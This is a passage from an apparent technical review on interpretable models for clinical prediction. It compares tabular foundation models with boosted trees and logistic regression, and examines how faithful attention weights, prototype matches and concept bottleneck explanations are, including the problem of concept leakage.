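Most comparisons so far have used forests, boosted trees or small neural networks as the black box. Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) describes 45 of them. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network that its developers train in advance to make predictions from tables in general. A hospital gives it a table of past patients and their outcomes, along with a new patient's record, and it returns a probability for the new patient's outcome without further training. An earlier version, TabPFN v2, was the most accurate method available for tables of up to 10,000 rows, and TabPFN 3 can use up to a million rows.

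Tabular foundation models have raised the standard that interpretable models need to meet on general benchmarks. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost across 49 datasets, a paired difference of 0.026 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.047). *TabTune* (2025) reports that these models are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. It also reports better calibration, with an average gap between predicted and observed frequencies below 5 percentage points for TabPFN and often above 8 for the older methods.

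Results on medical data are less consistent. These scores come from *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026):

| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 ± 0.022 | 0.842 ± 0.028 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 ± 0.041 | 0.901 ± 0.029 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 ± 0.008 | 0.995 ± 0.005 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill patients) | 0.981 ± 0.001 | 0.979 ± 0.001 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.819 ± 0.005 | 0.792 ± 0.010 |
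| eICU (intensive care) | 0.792 ± 0.002 | 0.759 ± 0.005 |

TabPFN's leads on the first three datasets are within the reported uncertainty, while XGBoost's leads on the two intensive-care datasets are well outside it. A study of intensive-care patients that used TabPFN as its only baseline could therefore have underestimated how much accuracy an interpretable model loses. Researchers should tune several black boxes and compare the interpretable model with the best one.

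The accuracy gaps between logistic regression and black boxes are mostly small. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) reports AUROCs for logistic regression and TabPFN, a black-box model, on nine clinical datasets. TabPFN scored higher on seven, but by 0.016 or less on six of these. On the COVID-19 data, for example, it scored 0.743 and logistic regression scored 0.727. The gap was much larger on the seventh, a kidney dataset, where TabPFN scored 0.818 and logistic regression scored 0.688. An additive model with curves might have recovered some of that difference.

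TabPFN scored 0.848 on SUPPORT2 in that study and 0.979 in the other. Different inputs or outcomes probably explain this, since a newer version alone is unlikely to have made so much difference. Comparing the interpretable model's score from one study with the black box's score from the other could therefore show a large gap that had nothing to do with interpretability.

### When to expect a gap

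An additive model loses accuracy when the effect of one input depends on another and the model has no term for the pair. An exaggerated, invented example concerns a clot-dissolving drug for stroke, which helps if a clot caused the stroke and harms if a bleed did. Suppose the four groups of patients are equally large and have these risks of death:

| | Stroke caused by a clot | Stroke caused by a bleed |
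|---|---|---|
| Drug given | 10% | 30% |
| Drug not given | 30% | 10% |

The average risk is 20% with or without the drug, and 20% for either cause. An additive model with no term for the combination of drug and cause would predict 20% for everyone, so its AUROC would be 0.5. Adding that term would give the correct risks and raise the AUROC to 0.66, the most these two inputs allow, while keeping the model readable.

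Pair terms do not capture effects that depend on three or more inputs acting together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes this as the main drawback of additive models, but says they remain competitive on tabular data, especially small tables. Madelon is an artificial dataset in which the useful inputs are informative mainly in combination and are mixed with hundreds of useless ones. In *RAD-TFM* (2026), logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.607 on Madelon, compared with 0.891 for XGBoost and 0.941 for TabPFN.

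Gaps can also be large when there are thousands of inputs. *RAD-TFM* includes ten tasks in which a model identifies the source of a tumour from the activity of its genes. TabPFN beat logistic regression on nine of them, and the largest gap was 0.986 to 0.711. Interactions between genes may explain part of the difference. But a regression with thousands of weights is hard to fit when patients are few, and a version that selected a small number of genes might have done better.

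Hu and colleagues note that clinical tables usually have a modest number of patients, a few carefully chosen inputs and a lot of noise from errors and missing values. Flexible models have little to gain from such data and may learn the noise. The inputs also often have roughly linear effects. *Machine Learning-Based Frailty Prediction and Classification in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a review, found that regression performed about as well as forests or boosting in several studies, and suggests that age, existing illnesses and physical functioning have fairly linear effects on frailty.

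A very large sample makes an accuracy gap easier to detect and gives a black box enough data to learn any complicated patterns that exist. Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction*, studied 3.5 million people in Sweden, of whom 142,327 broke a hip. They started with almost 140,000 possible inputs. DeepSurv, a neural network for time-to-event data, had an AUROC of 0.88 for fractures within two years with 2,500 inputs and 0.87 with 35. Cox models with 35 and 400 inputs had similar AUROCs, and both kinds of model were well calibrated. The researchers did not test either kind outside Sweden.

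Hu and colleagues expect machine learning to have its clearest advantage on images, free text and raw signals, but they give no figures for its size. For example, a ten-second heart tracing with 500 readings per second contains 5,000 numbers for each electrode view. An additive model could have a separate curve for each number, but the thousandth reading might fall on the peak of a heartbeat in one patient and between beats in another, so its curve would mean almost nothing. A neural network can learn to recognise the shape of a beat wherever it occurs.

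An additive model can use a signal like this only after someone reduces it to meaningful quantities, such as the heart rate or the width of each beat. Karim and colleagues reduced their intensive-care data this way, summarizing 24 hours of each vital sign in six numbers. No model that uses such a summary, including the black box, can detect a pattern the summary leaves out, so a comparison based only on summaries can miss the accuracy that a model of the raw signal would have gained.

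## Attention and prototype networks

Unlike additive models, attention networks and prototype networks can learn directly from visits, words or pixels, and they produce an explanation as they make a prediction. An attention network calculates a weight for each visit or word. A prototype network compares parts of an image with stored examples and shows the doctor the closest matches. The networks do use these weights and matches to make predictions, but they may not mean what a doctor assumes.

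### How RETAIN weights visits and codes

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, presented an attention network that predicts whether a primary-care patient will develop heart failure. Its inputs are the codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures from each visit in an 18-month period. The usual black box for such data is a recurrent network, which goes through the visits in order and keeps a running summary. Information from all the visits mixes in that summary, so nobody can tell which visit mattered. RETAIN uses recurrent networks only to calculate weights:

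1. It represents each visit as a list of numbers, by adding up a learned list for every code in the visit.
2. A recurrent network goes through the visits from latest to earliest and gives each one a weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. Another recurrent network gives each number in each visit's list its own weight, between −1 and 1.
4. RETAIN multiplies the lists by both sets of weights and adds up the results across visits.
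5. A logistic regression converts this total into a risk.

Everything after the weights is multiplication and addition, so the log-odds split exactly into one contribution per code:

log-odds = constant + sum over all codes of (visit weight × code's score in that visit)

The score combines the learned numbers for the code with the weights from step 3.

Choi and colleagues trained and tested their models on 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 without. RETAIN had an AUROC of 0.8705 and an ordinary recurrent network 0.8706, each with an uncertainty of about 0.008, so RETAIN's readable structure did not measurably reduce performance. Logistic regression reached only 0.790, but its input was just the total count of each code, without order or timing.

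The contributions describe the final sum correctly, but they treat the weights as fixed, and the weights also depend on the patient's codes. Take an invented patient whose latest visit includes heart valve disease, with a score of 3, and a blood thinner, with a score of 0. An older visit includes a skin lesion, with a score of 0.5. Suppose the network gives the latest visit less weight when the blood thinner is present, and the scores stay the same:

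| | With the blood thinner | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of latest visit | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Weight of older visit | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Contribution of valve disease | 1.50 | 2.40 |
| Contribution of blood thinner | 0 | none |
| Contribution of skin lesion | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Constant | −3 | −3 |
| Log-odds | −1.25 | −0.50 |
| Risk | 22% | 38% |

The blood thinner's contribution is 0, but deleting it raises the predicted risk by 16 percentage points. It affects the prediction only through the attention weights, and the explanation doesn't show how those weights are computed.

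Choi and colleagues' example shows a milder version of this. When they added two kinds of drug for an irregular heartbeat to one patient's record, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions, and the contributions of valve disease and the irregular heartbeat in the last visit also shrank. A removal test would have measured the full effect of each code, but the researchers assessed the explanations by examining this one patient. The explanation is plausible because recent heart problems had large contributions and older skin problems had small ones.

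### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged the use of attention weights as reasons for a model's predictions. Two of their tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC-IV hospital database. One was to detect whether a summary carried the code for diabetes, and the other was to tell chronic from acute anaemia. Their main models processed the text in both directions with a recurrent network, then used attention to weight the words.

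They first compared the attention weights with the effect of deleting each word. On the hospital tasks, the average rank correlation was between 0.41 and 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between the weights and gradients was between 0.40 and 0.47 for the recurrent networks but at least 0.75 for simpler ones that processed each word separately. Recurrent networks mix information between words, which probably explains much of the difference. After a recurrent network has processed a summary, the numbers at the position of the word "insulin" also carry information from the words around it, so a high weight there need not mean that "insulin" itself mattered. RETAIN avoids this particular problem by keeping the visits separate until the final sum.

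Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one experiment, they shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They often found very different weights that gave practically the same prediction. For a negative film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the output. They argue that a heatmap of the original weights is misleading if different weights would have given the same answer.

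The exception was summaries that the network classified as diabetic, where changing the attention weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words strongly indicate diabetes, and the predicted probability of diabetes drops if the network gives them little weight. Summaries with no sign of diabetes lack such words, so it is not surprising that almost any weights lead to "no diabetes".

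In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply that a network computes its attention weights with components trained together with the rest of the model, so inserting weights by hand, separately for each text, does not show that any trained network would produce them. They also argue that attention can provide one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention at all. Forcing equal weights on every word reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia. It made almost no difference on two news tasks, so they dropped those tasks, reasoning that changing weights a network doesn't need can't show whether attention explains its predictions. They also trained the same network from eight random starting points. For summaries of patients without diabetes, the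 attention weights already varied a lot between runs, which makes the different weights found by Jain and Wallace less surprising.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to copy the original predictions with different attention. The average difference in attention was 0.41 for diabetes, with no loss of F1, and 0.48 for anaemia, out of a possible 0.69. Pushing the difference close to the maximum reduced the diabetes network's F1 to 0.643. Attention could therefore vary while predictions stayed similar, but by less than the hand-made changes had suggested.

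Finally, they gave the weights from each network to a simple model that scores every word without its context:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes (F1) | Anaemia (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Network trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights helped the simple model on both tasks, so they were not arbitrary. But this experiment has the same limitation as ROAR, the test that retrains a model after removing inputs. The experiment shows that the highly weighted words contain information about the diagnosis, but not that the original network relied on them.

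A second network that gives the same answers with different attention does not refute the original network's explanation, because it may reach those answers in another way. Wiegreffe and Pinter still accept that such networks should make researchers hesitate before treating attention as the only true explanation of a prediction. Neither side showed that raw attention weights are faithful, and a removal test on the model in question is a more direct way to find out.

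Attention may explain a model's decisions better when combined with gradients. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith deleted words in the order of importance each method gave them and recorded how soon the decision changed. Attention multiplied by its gradient ranked the words better than attention alone.

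### Gradient-weighted attention on hospital records

Fan and colleagues tested this combination on MIMIC-IV, using PyHealth, an open-source software library. Their models used diagnosis codes, laboratory results and the times between them to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The datasets ranged from 137,778 to 220,853 patients or samples.

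For each task they trained a transformer, a recurrent network called StageNet, and StageNet with an added attention layer. They applied six explanation methods and a random ranking to about 1,000 samples per task. Besides LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, the methods were:

- Gradient-weighted attention, which multiplies the attention maps by their gradients and combines them across layers. It works only on the two models with attention.
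- DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity for a reference input and passes the differences back layer by layer.
- GIM, which adjusts the gradients because later parts of a network can compensate when an important input disappears.

The researchers scored each explanation by multiplying its comprehensiveness by 1 minus its sufficiency. The table shows how often the method in each row beat the one in each column. There were nine combinations of model and task, six of them with attention.

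| Method | Random | LIME | DeepLIFT | GIM | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 5/6 | 4/6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9/9 | 9/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 7/9 | |
| SHAP | 9/9 | 7/9 | 6/9 | 6/9 | | 2/9 |
| GIM | 7/9 | 5/9 | 5/9 | | 3/9 | 1/9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6/9 | 5/9 | | 4/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 |
| LIME | 6/9 | | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 0/9 |

LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than the random ranking in three of nine comparisons. All three of DeepLIFT's worse results were on models with attention. LIME used only 200 altered copies of each record. More copies might have improved its explanations but would have made it even slower.

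Fan and colleagues describe gradient-weighted attention as consistently the most faithful method. Its record against the random ranking supports its use, but its 4-to-2 lead over integrated gradients is uncertain. If the two methods were equally good, gradient-weighted attention would still do at least that well about a third of the time. The counts also ignore the size of each win. Its advantage in speed is clearer, as it ran about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. By the study's estimates, it could explain every death prediction in roughly three hours, whereas LIME would take days.

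Each comparison in the table is between two explanations of the same model, which avoids the problems of comparing scores between models. The table therefore cannot show that adding attention made StageNet easier to explain faithfully, but it does show that a model with attention can use a fast method that performs well.

The researchers also say that adding attention does not harm accuracy. Their own figures are less clear:

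| Measure | StageNet | StageNet with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, AUROC | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
| Death, F1 | 0.619 | 0.610 | 0.527 |
| Ketoacidosis, AUROC | 0.860 | 0.845 | 0.840 |
| Ketoacidosis, precision-recall area | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.108 |
| Ketoacidosis, F1 | 0.168 | 0.057 | 0.094 |
| Length of stay, accuracy | 58.6% | 58.2% | 24.3% |

For ketoacidosis, adding attention reduced F1 by two-thirds. That drop may exaggerate the harm, because F1 depends on the threshold for predicting the condition. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms across all thresholds, hardly changed. Accuracy rose from 99.5% to 99.6%, which suggests that the version with attention flagged fewer patients. A lower threshold might recover much of the lost F1.

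The AUROC also fell by about 0.015 on both tasks scored with it, which is as large as many of the gaps between interpretable models and black boxes on patient records. Fan and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the loss could be due to chance, but the table does not support a claim of no loss. The transformer's failure on length of stay also affects the comparison of explanations. The researchers blame this failure for gradient-weighted attention's poor result with that model and task.

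### How a prototype network scores an image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing its parts with patches from training images. They developed it on photographs of 200 bird species. A convolutional network first turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with its own list of numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length, and each species has ten. ProtoPNet measures the squared distance d between a prototype and every cell, and converts it into a similarity:

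similarity = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The network keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results for each species.

Suppose a prototype network for mammograms has one prototype for a spiky margin and one for a smooth margin, each with a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. The closest cell to the spiky prototype has a squared distance of 0.05, so its similarity is log(1.05/0.05) = log 21, or about 3.0. The closest cell to the smooth prototype has a squared distance of 0.5, so its similarity is log(1.5/0.5) = log 3, or about 1.1. Converting these scores to probabilities gives 21/(21 + 3), or 87.5%, for a spiky margin.

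During training, ProtoPNet moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. Each prototype is then the network's exact representation of part of a real image, and a doctor can look at that part. Chen and colleagues contrast this with post-hoc methods, because ProtoPNet uses its comparisons with the prototypes to calculate its prediction.

The pictures showing where a match occurred are less exact than the numbers. ProtoPNet enlarges its grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. But in a deep convolutional network, each cell of the grid can depend on an area much larger than the box, so the match may partly reflect something outside it. SAP-ViT's final patches have the same weakness.

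Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet's accuracy with that of the same networks without prototypes:

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Prototypes lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points on four of the networks and raised it on the two VGG networks. The most accurate ProtoPNet was about two points below the best ordinary network. Summing the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but tripled the number of prototypes in the explanation.

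### Prototypes for breast masses

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapted ProtoPNet to mammograms, using 1,136 images from 484 patients. Radiologists judge a breast mass partly by its margin. A clearly defined edge is reassuring, while a spiky one suggests cancer. The model compares a mass with prototypes for each type of margin, predicts the type, and uses the margin scores to predict malignancy.

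The researchers first tried an unmodified ProtoPNet. It was accurate on validation images, but it often matched prototypes to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The prototypes were useful because they made visible a flaw that was not apparent from the accuracy figures.

To correct it, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on just 30 images. Barnett and colleagues then penalized the model during training whenever a prototype matched an area outside the marks or an image of a different class. They also averaged each prototype's several highest similarities instead of keeping only the top one, which greatly improved performance.

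The network's reported accuracy in classifying margins was no lower than that of a black-box network trained on the same data. However, the margin is only an intermediate finding, and the decision to take a biopsy depends on the risk of cancer.

Because the penalty trains the model to place its matches where a radiologist would, well-placed matches are no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. The penalty changes the model's calculation, so it probably made the model rely more on the margin, but a cell inside the marked area can still carry information from outside it. Barnett and colleagues state that the explanation is guaranteed to match the model's reasoning. This is true of the similarity scores, but less certain for the pictures that represent them.

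### When the network and the eye disagree

A doctor who sees two matching patches will assume that the network matched them because of the features that make them look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using ProtoPNets trained to recognize birds.

The researchers first added noise to photographs, too faint for a person to see and calculated to move a match to the wrong place. In one example, the network had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. After the noise was added, it found a closer match on the bird's stomach but still identified the species correctly. Across 200 correctly classified photographs, the researchers could move at least one of the top five matches in 99.5% of cases for one network and 93% for another. Training the networks to resist such noise reduced these rates to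 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 percentage points.

Noise like this does not arise by accident, so their other experiment is more relevant to hospitals. They saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which look almost the same as the originals. They then tested the networks on photographs compressed in the same way and on the originals:

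| Underlying network | Accuracy, same compression as in training | Accuracy, original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The networks had learned to use the compression as a clue to the species. When the researchers removed it, the similarity to the top prototypes dropped sharply, although a person would still have seen the same head or wing. The explanation did not reveal the problem. Similarly, a doctor might see two spiky margins side by side when the network had partly matched the file format. This could happen if a cancer centre supplied most of the malignant scans in a training set and stored them differently from the other hospitals.

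The similarity scores were correct throughout, but reading them as visual resemblance was a mistake. In Rizzo and colleagues' terms, the scores are the evidence and visual resemblance is the interpretation. Radiologists' outlines cannot solve this problem, because compression affects the whole image, including the part inside the outline.

Compressing a random half of the images during training largely restored accuracy, to between 76% and 78% on the original images, and made the similarities more stable. But developers can remove the clue this way only if they know about it. Hoffmann and colleagues used only photographs of birds, where people easily notice a nonsensical match. They warn that such errors would be harder to spot in medical images, and suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound could have similar effects.

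Medical researchers have seldom tested whether prototype explanations are faithful. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, reviewed 486 medical-imaging studies that used prototypes, most of them published since 2024. They examined 101 in detail, chosen mainly for new designs or less common tasks. Many of these use prototypes for purposes other than explanation, such as learning from few examples. Only 26 offer explanations based on image parts or past cases, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful. Studies with users do not fill this gap. The study of sonographers in Nicolson (2024), *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, could show whether a prototype model's explanations helped them, but not whether the explanations were faithful.

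Two easy checks would test for the weaknesses described here. A developer can cover everything outside the highlighted box and see whether the similarity score stays high, which tests whether the match depends on the region the doctor is shown. The developer can also save the same scan in another format, or add noise typical of another scanner, and see whether the model still selects the same prototypes.

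## Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A concept bottleneck model first examines the image to estimate a fixed list of named findings, called concepts, such as bone spurs or a spiky outline. It then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone. The bottleneck is this short list of numbers, which all information from the image has to pass through. The doctor sees a name for each finding, whereas a prototype network shows two matching patches and the doctor has to work out what they have in common. Parveen and Zia's lung-nodule network is a concept bottleneck model.

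### Two steps and three ways to train them

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and showed how to build it into almost any neural network. The model consists of two functions:

findings = g(image)

diagnosis = f(findings)

The first function, g, is usually a large image network. The second, f, can be as simple as a weighted sum. Developers need training images labelled with the findings as well as the diagnosis, which *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes as a substantial burden. They can then train the two functions in three ways:

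- In independent training, g learns to predict the findings that experts recorded, and f learns to predict the diagnosis from the experts' findings. When the model is in use, f receives g's estimates instead.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's estimates, including the mistaken ones.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimizing (error in the diagnosis) + λ × (error in the findings).

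In joint training, λ sets how much weight the findings get. If λ is 0, nothing ties the numbers in the bottleneck to the findings, and the model is an ordinary black box. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

### Grading arthritis on knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays. The models graded the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, using ten findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They also trained models to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

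| Model | Knees: typical error in the grade | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 17.5% |
| Standard network that also learned the findings | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 16.2% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and two of the three versions did slightly better than the standard network. Much of this gain seems to have come from the extra labels, because a network without a bottleneck also improved when it learned to predict the findings (last row). On the bird photographs, the bottleneck models' error rates were 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points higher than the standard network's.

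Knee X-rays are a favourable case because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade. A list of visible findings would probably leave out more of the information needed to predict a biopsy result.

The knee models were also harder to interpret than their design suggests. Their second step was a small three-layer neural network, so a doctor could see the ten estimated findings but not how the model combined them.

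### Correcting a finding

A doctor who disagrees with one of the findings can change it and recalculate the diagnosis. Take an invented knee model whose second step is a weighted sum of two findings, each rated from 0 to 3:

grade = 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs

The model estimates narrowing at 1 and spurs at 2, which gives a grade of 1.6. The radiologist sees that the supposed spurs are an image artefact and sets their value to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.8. The correction also shows how much the prediction depended on the spurs, as a removal test with a realistic substitute would.

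Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the models' estimates with the findings recorded in the dataset. Correcting just two findings reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, and corrections from a radiologist whose readings differed from the recorded findings would presumably reduce the error less.

The independent model had the lowest error when all ten findings were corrected, because its second step was trained on correct findings. Without corrections, it was slightly less accurate than the other two. A joint model with λ set to only 0.01 became slightly worse when given the true findings. Its second step had evidently learned to use the numbers in the bottleneck for something other than the findings they were named after.

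### How leakage works

Suppose another invented model predicts severe arthritis from a single finding, bone spurs. The first step returns the probability of a spur, and anything above 0.5 counts as "spur present". During joint training, the first step has learned to return 0.60 for a knee with a spur and a normal joint space, and 0.62 for a knee with a spur and a narrow one. The second step is:

log-odds = 200 × (probability of a spur − 0.61)

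| | Knee A | Knee B |
|---|---|---|
| Bone spur | yes | yes |
| Joint space | normal | narrow |
| Estimated probability of a spur | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Predicted risk of severe arthritis | 12% | 88% |
| Predicted risk after a doctor confirms the spur (probability set to 1) | 100% | 100% |

The model is right about the spur in both knees, so its findings look perfectly accurate. But the doctor sees two nearly identical estimates and two very different risks. The 0.02 difference between the estimates carries information about the joint space, which is not on the list of findings. Information that passes through a predicted concept beyond the concept itself is called leakage. Leakage also makes corrections dangerous, because when the doctor correctly confirms the spur in knee A, the predicted risk jumps from 12% to almost 100%.

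*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how leakage could happen in cancer care. A model recommends treatment from findings in a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those findings do not cover. Training may therefore lead the model to encode signs of spread in the number labelled "grade". A doctor who corrects the grade would then overwrite the information about spread as well.

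### Evidence from knees and handwritten digits

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, returned to the knee X-rays and trained models with only one finding in the bottleneck. They compared each model with one that received the true value of that finding. The table gives the typical error for three of the ten findings and for all ten together:

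| Model | Finding 1 only | Finding 6 only | Finding 10 only | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True value of the finding | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Even the true value of finding 10 predicts the grade poorly, with an error of 0.80. Yet the joint model did almost as well using only the number labelled "finding 10" as it did using all ten, so that number must have carried much other information about the knee. This joint model used the same λ as the one Koh and colleagues reported, so the leakage did not come from an unusual setting.

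The sequential and independent models stayed much closer to the true finding, but they also slightly outperformed it on findings 1 and 6. Some of this may be harmless, because a continuous estimate can be less noisy than a radiologist's whole-number rating.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage can occur without joint training. The task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and could not help distinguish odd from even. They trained the concept predictor without reference to the task, then trained a second model to predict odd or even from its probabilities. The second model was 69% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

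This happens because a probability depends on how close an image is to the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 1 does, so it gets a higher probability of being a 4 even though the answer for both is "no". The second step can use these differences to estimate which digit the image shows. In a medical model, a low probability of a spiky outline could similarly give information about other features of a nodule's shape.

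An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse. In another experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no facts were true. A model given the true values of only two facts could reach an AUROC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with those two concepts reached 0.999, so it must have passed information about the third fact through them.

Rounding every concept probability to yes or no blocks most leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding lowered accuracy to about 50% on tasks where the concepts were uninformative by design. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that it may not stop all leakage, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe an image surprisingly well. Rounding also discards real uncertainty about a finding.

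### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For one concept, their concepts-task leakage score compares the predicted concept with the true one. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as:

leakage = [information in the predicted concept about the label − information in the true concept about the label] / uncertainty about the label

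In an invented example, 50 of 100 knees have severe arthritis, and a spur is present in 40 of the severe knees and 10 of the others. The uncertainty about the label, severe or not, is 1 bit. Knowing whether there is a spur reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the true concept provides 0.28 bits. If every knee's label can be determined from the predicted probabilities, they provide the full 1 bit, and the leakage score is (1 − 0.28) / 1 = 0.72. Negative scores count as zero.

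A second score, for interconcept leakage, measures how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than the true concepts do. Parisini and colleagues found that the two scores strongly predicted how well models responded to corrections.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage does not visibly harm a model's performance. Leakage therefore has to be scored separately from accuracy. The paper proposes another leakage score, based on how much better the learned concepts predict the label than the true concepts do, starting with the concepts least related to the label.

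However, a low score does not prove that the explanation is faithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated the concepts-task score for four designs. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the label from the image. A high score shows that the predicted concepts contain extra information, but not that the second step uses it.

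### Wrong names and extra information

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage from another failure, in which a concept score does not measure the concept it is named after. The paper covers bottlenecks that developers add to an already trained network. The network stays fixed, a new layer converts its internal numbers into concept scores, and a simple classifier makes the prediction from those scores. Developers often lack concept labels for their own images, so they train the new layer on a different image collection or use labels generated by software.

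The researchers used artificial pictures of single objects that varied in shape, colour and texture, so that they knew the true concepts and the correct rule for turning them into one of 36 classes. They tested each concept layer with a last step trained on its scores and with the correct rule:

| How the concept layer learned | Accuracy of the concepts | Final accuracy, trained last step | Final accuracy, correct rule |
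|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Same kind of picture, 25% of labels wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Same kind of picture, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Same kind of picture, labels from an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained last step was almost perfect every time because it learned to use whatever information the scores contained. The correct rule often failed because it assumes, as a doctor would, that each score measures the concept it is named after. With the object detector's labels, the rule was barely better than guessing, even though 85% of the concept scores were right. The detector often missed concepts that were present, but most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a layer can get most of them right by predicting "absent". Medical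 findings are often rare too, so their average accuracy can be as misleading as overall accuracy is when predicting rare deaths.

Random mistakes in the labels did little harm because, unlike consistent ones, they cancelled out during training. If labelling software marked every large nodule as spiky, the model would learn to detect size and label it as spikiness. The "spiculation" estimates of Tushar and colleagues also matched actual spiculation poorly.

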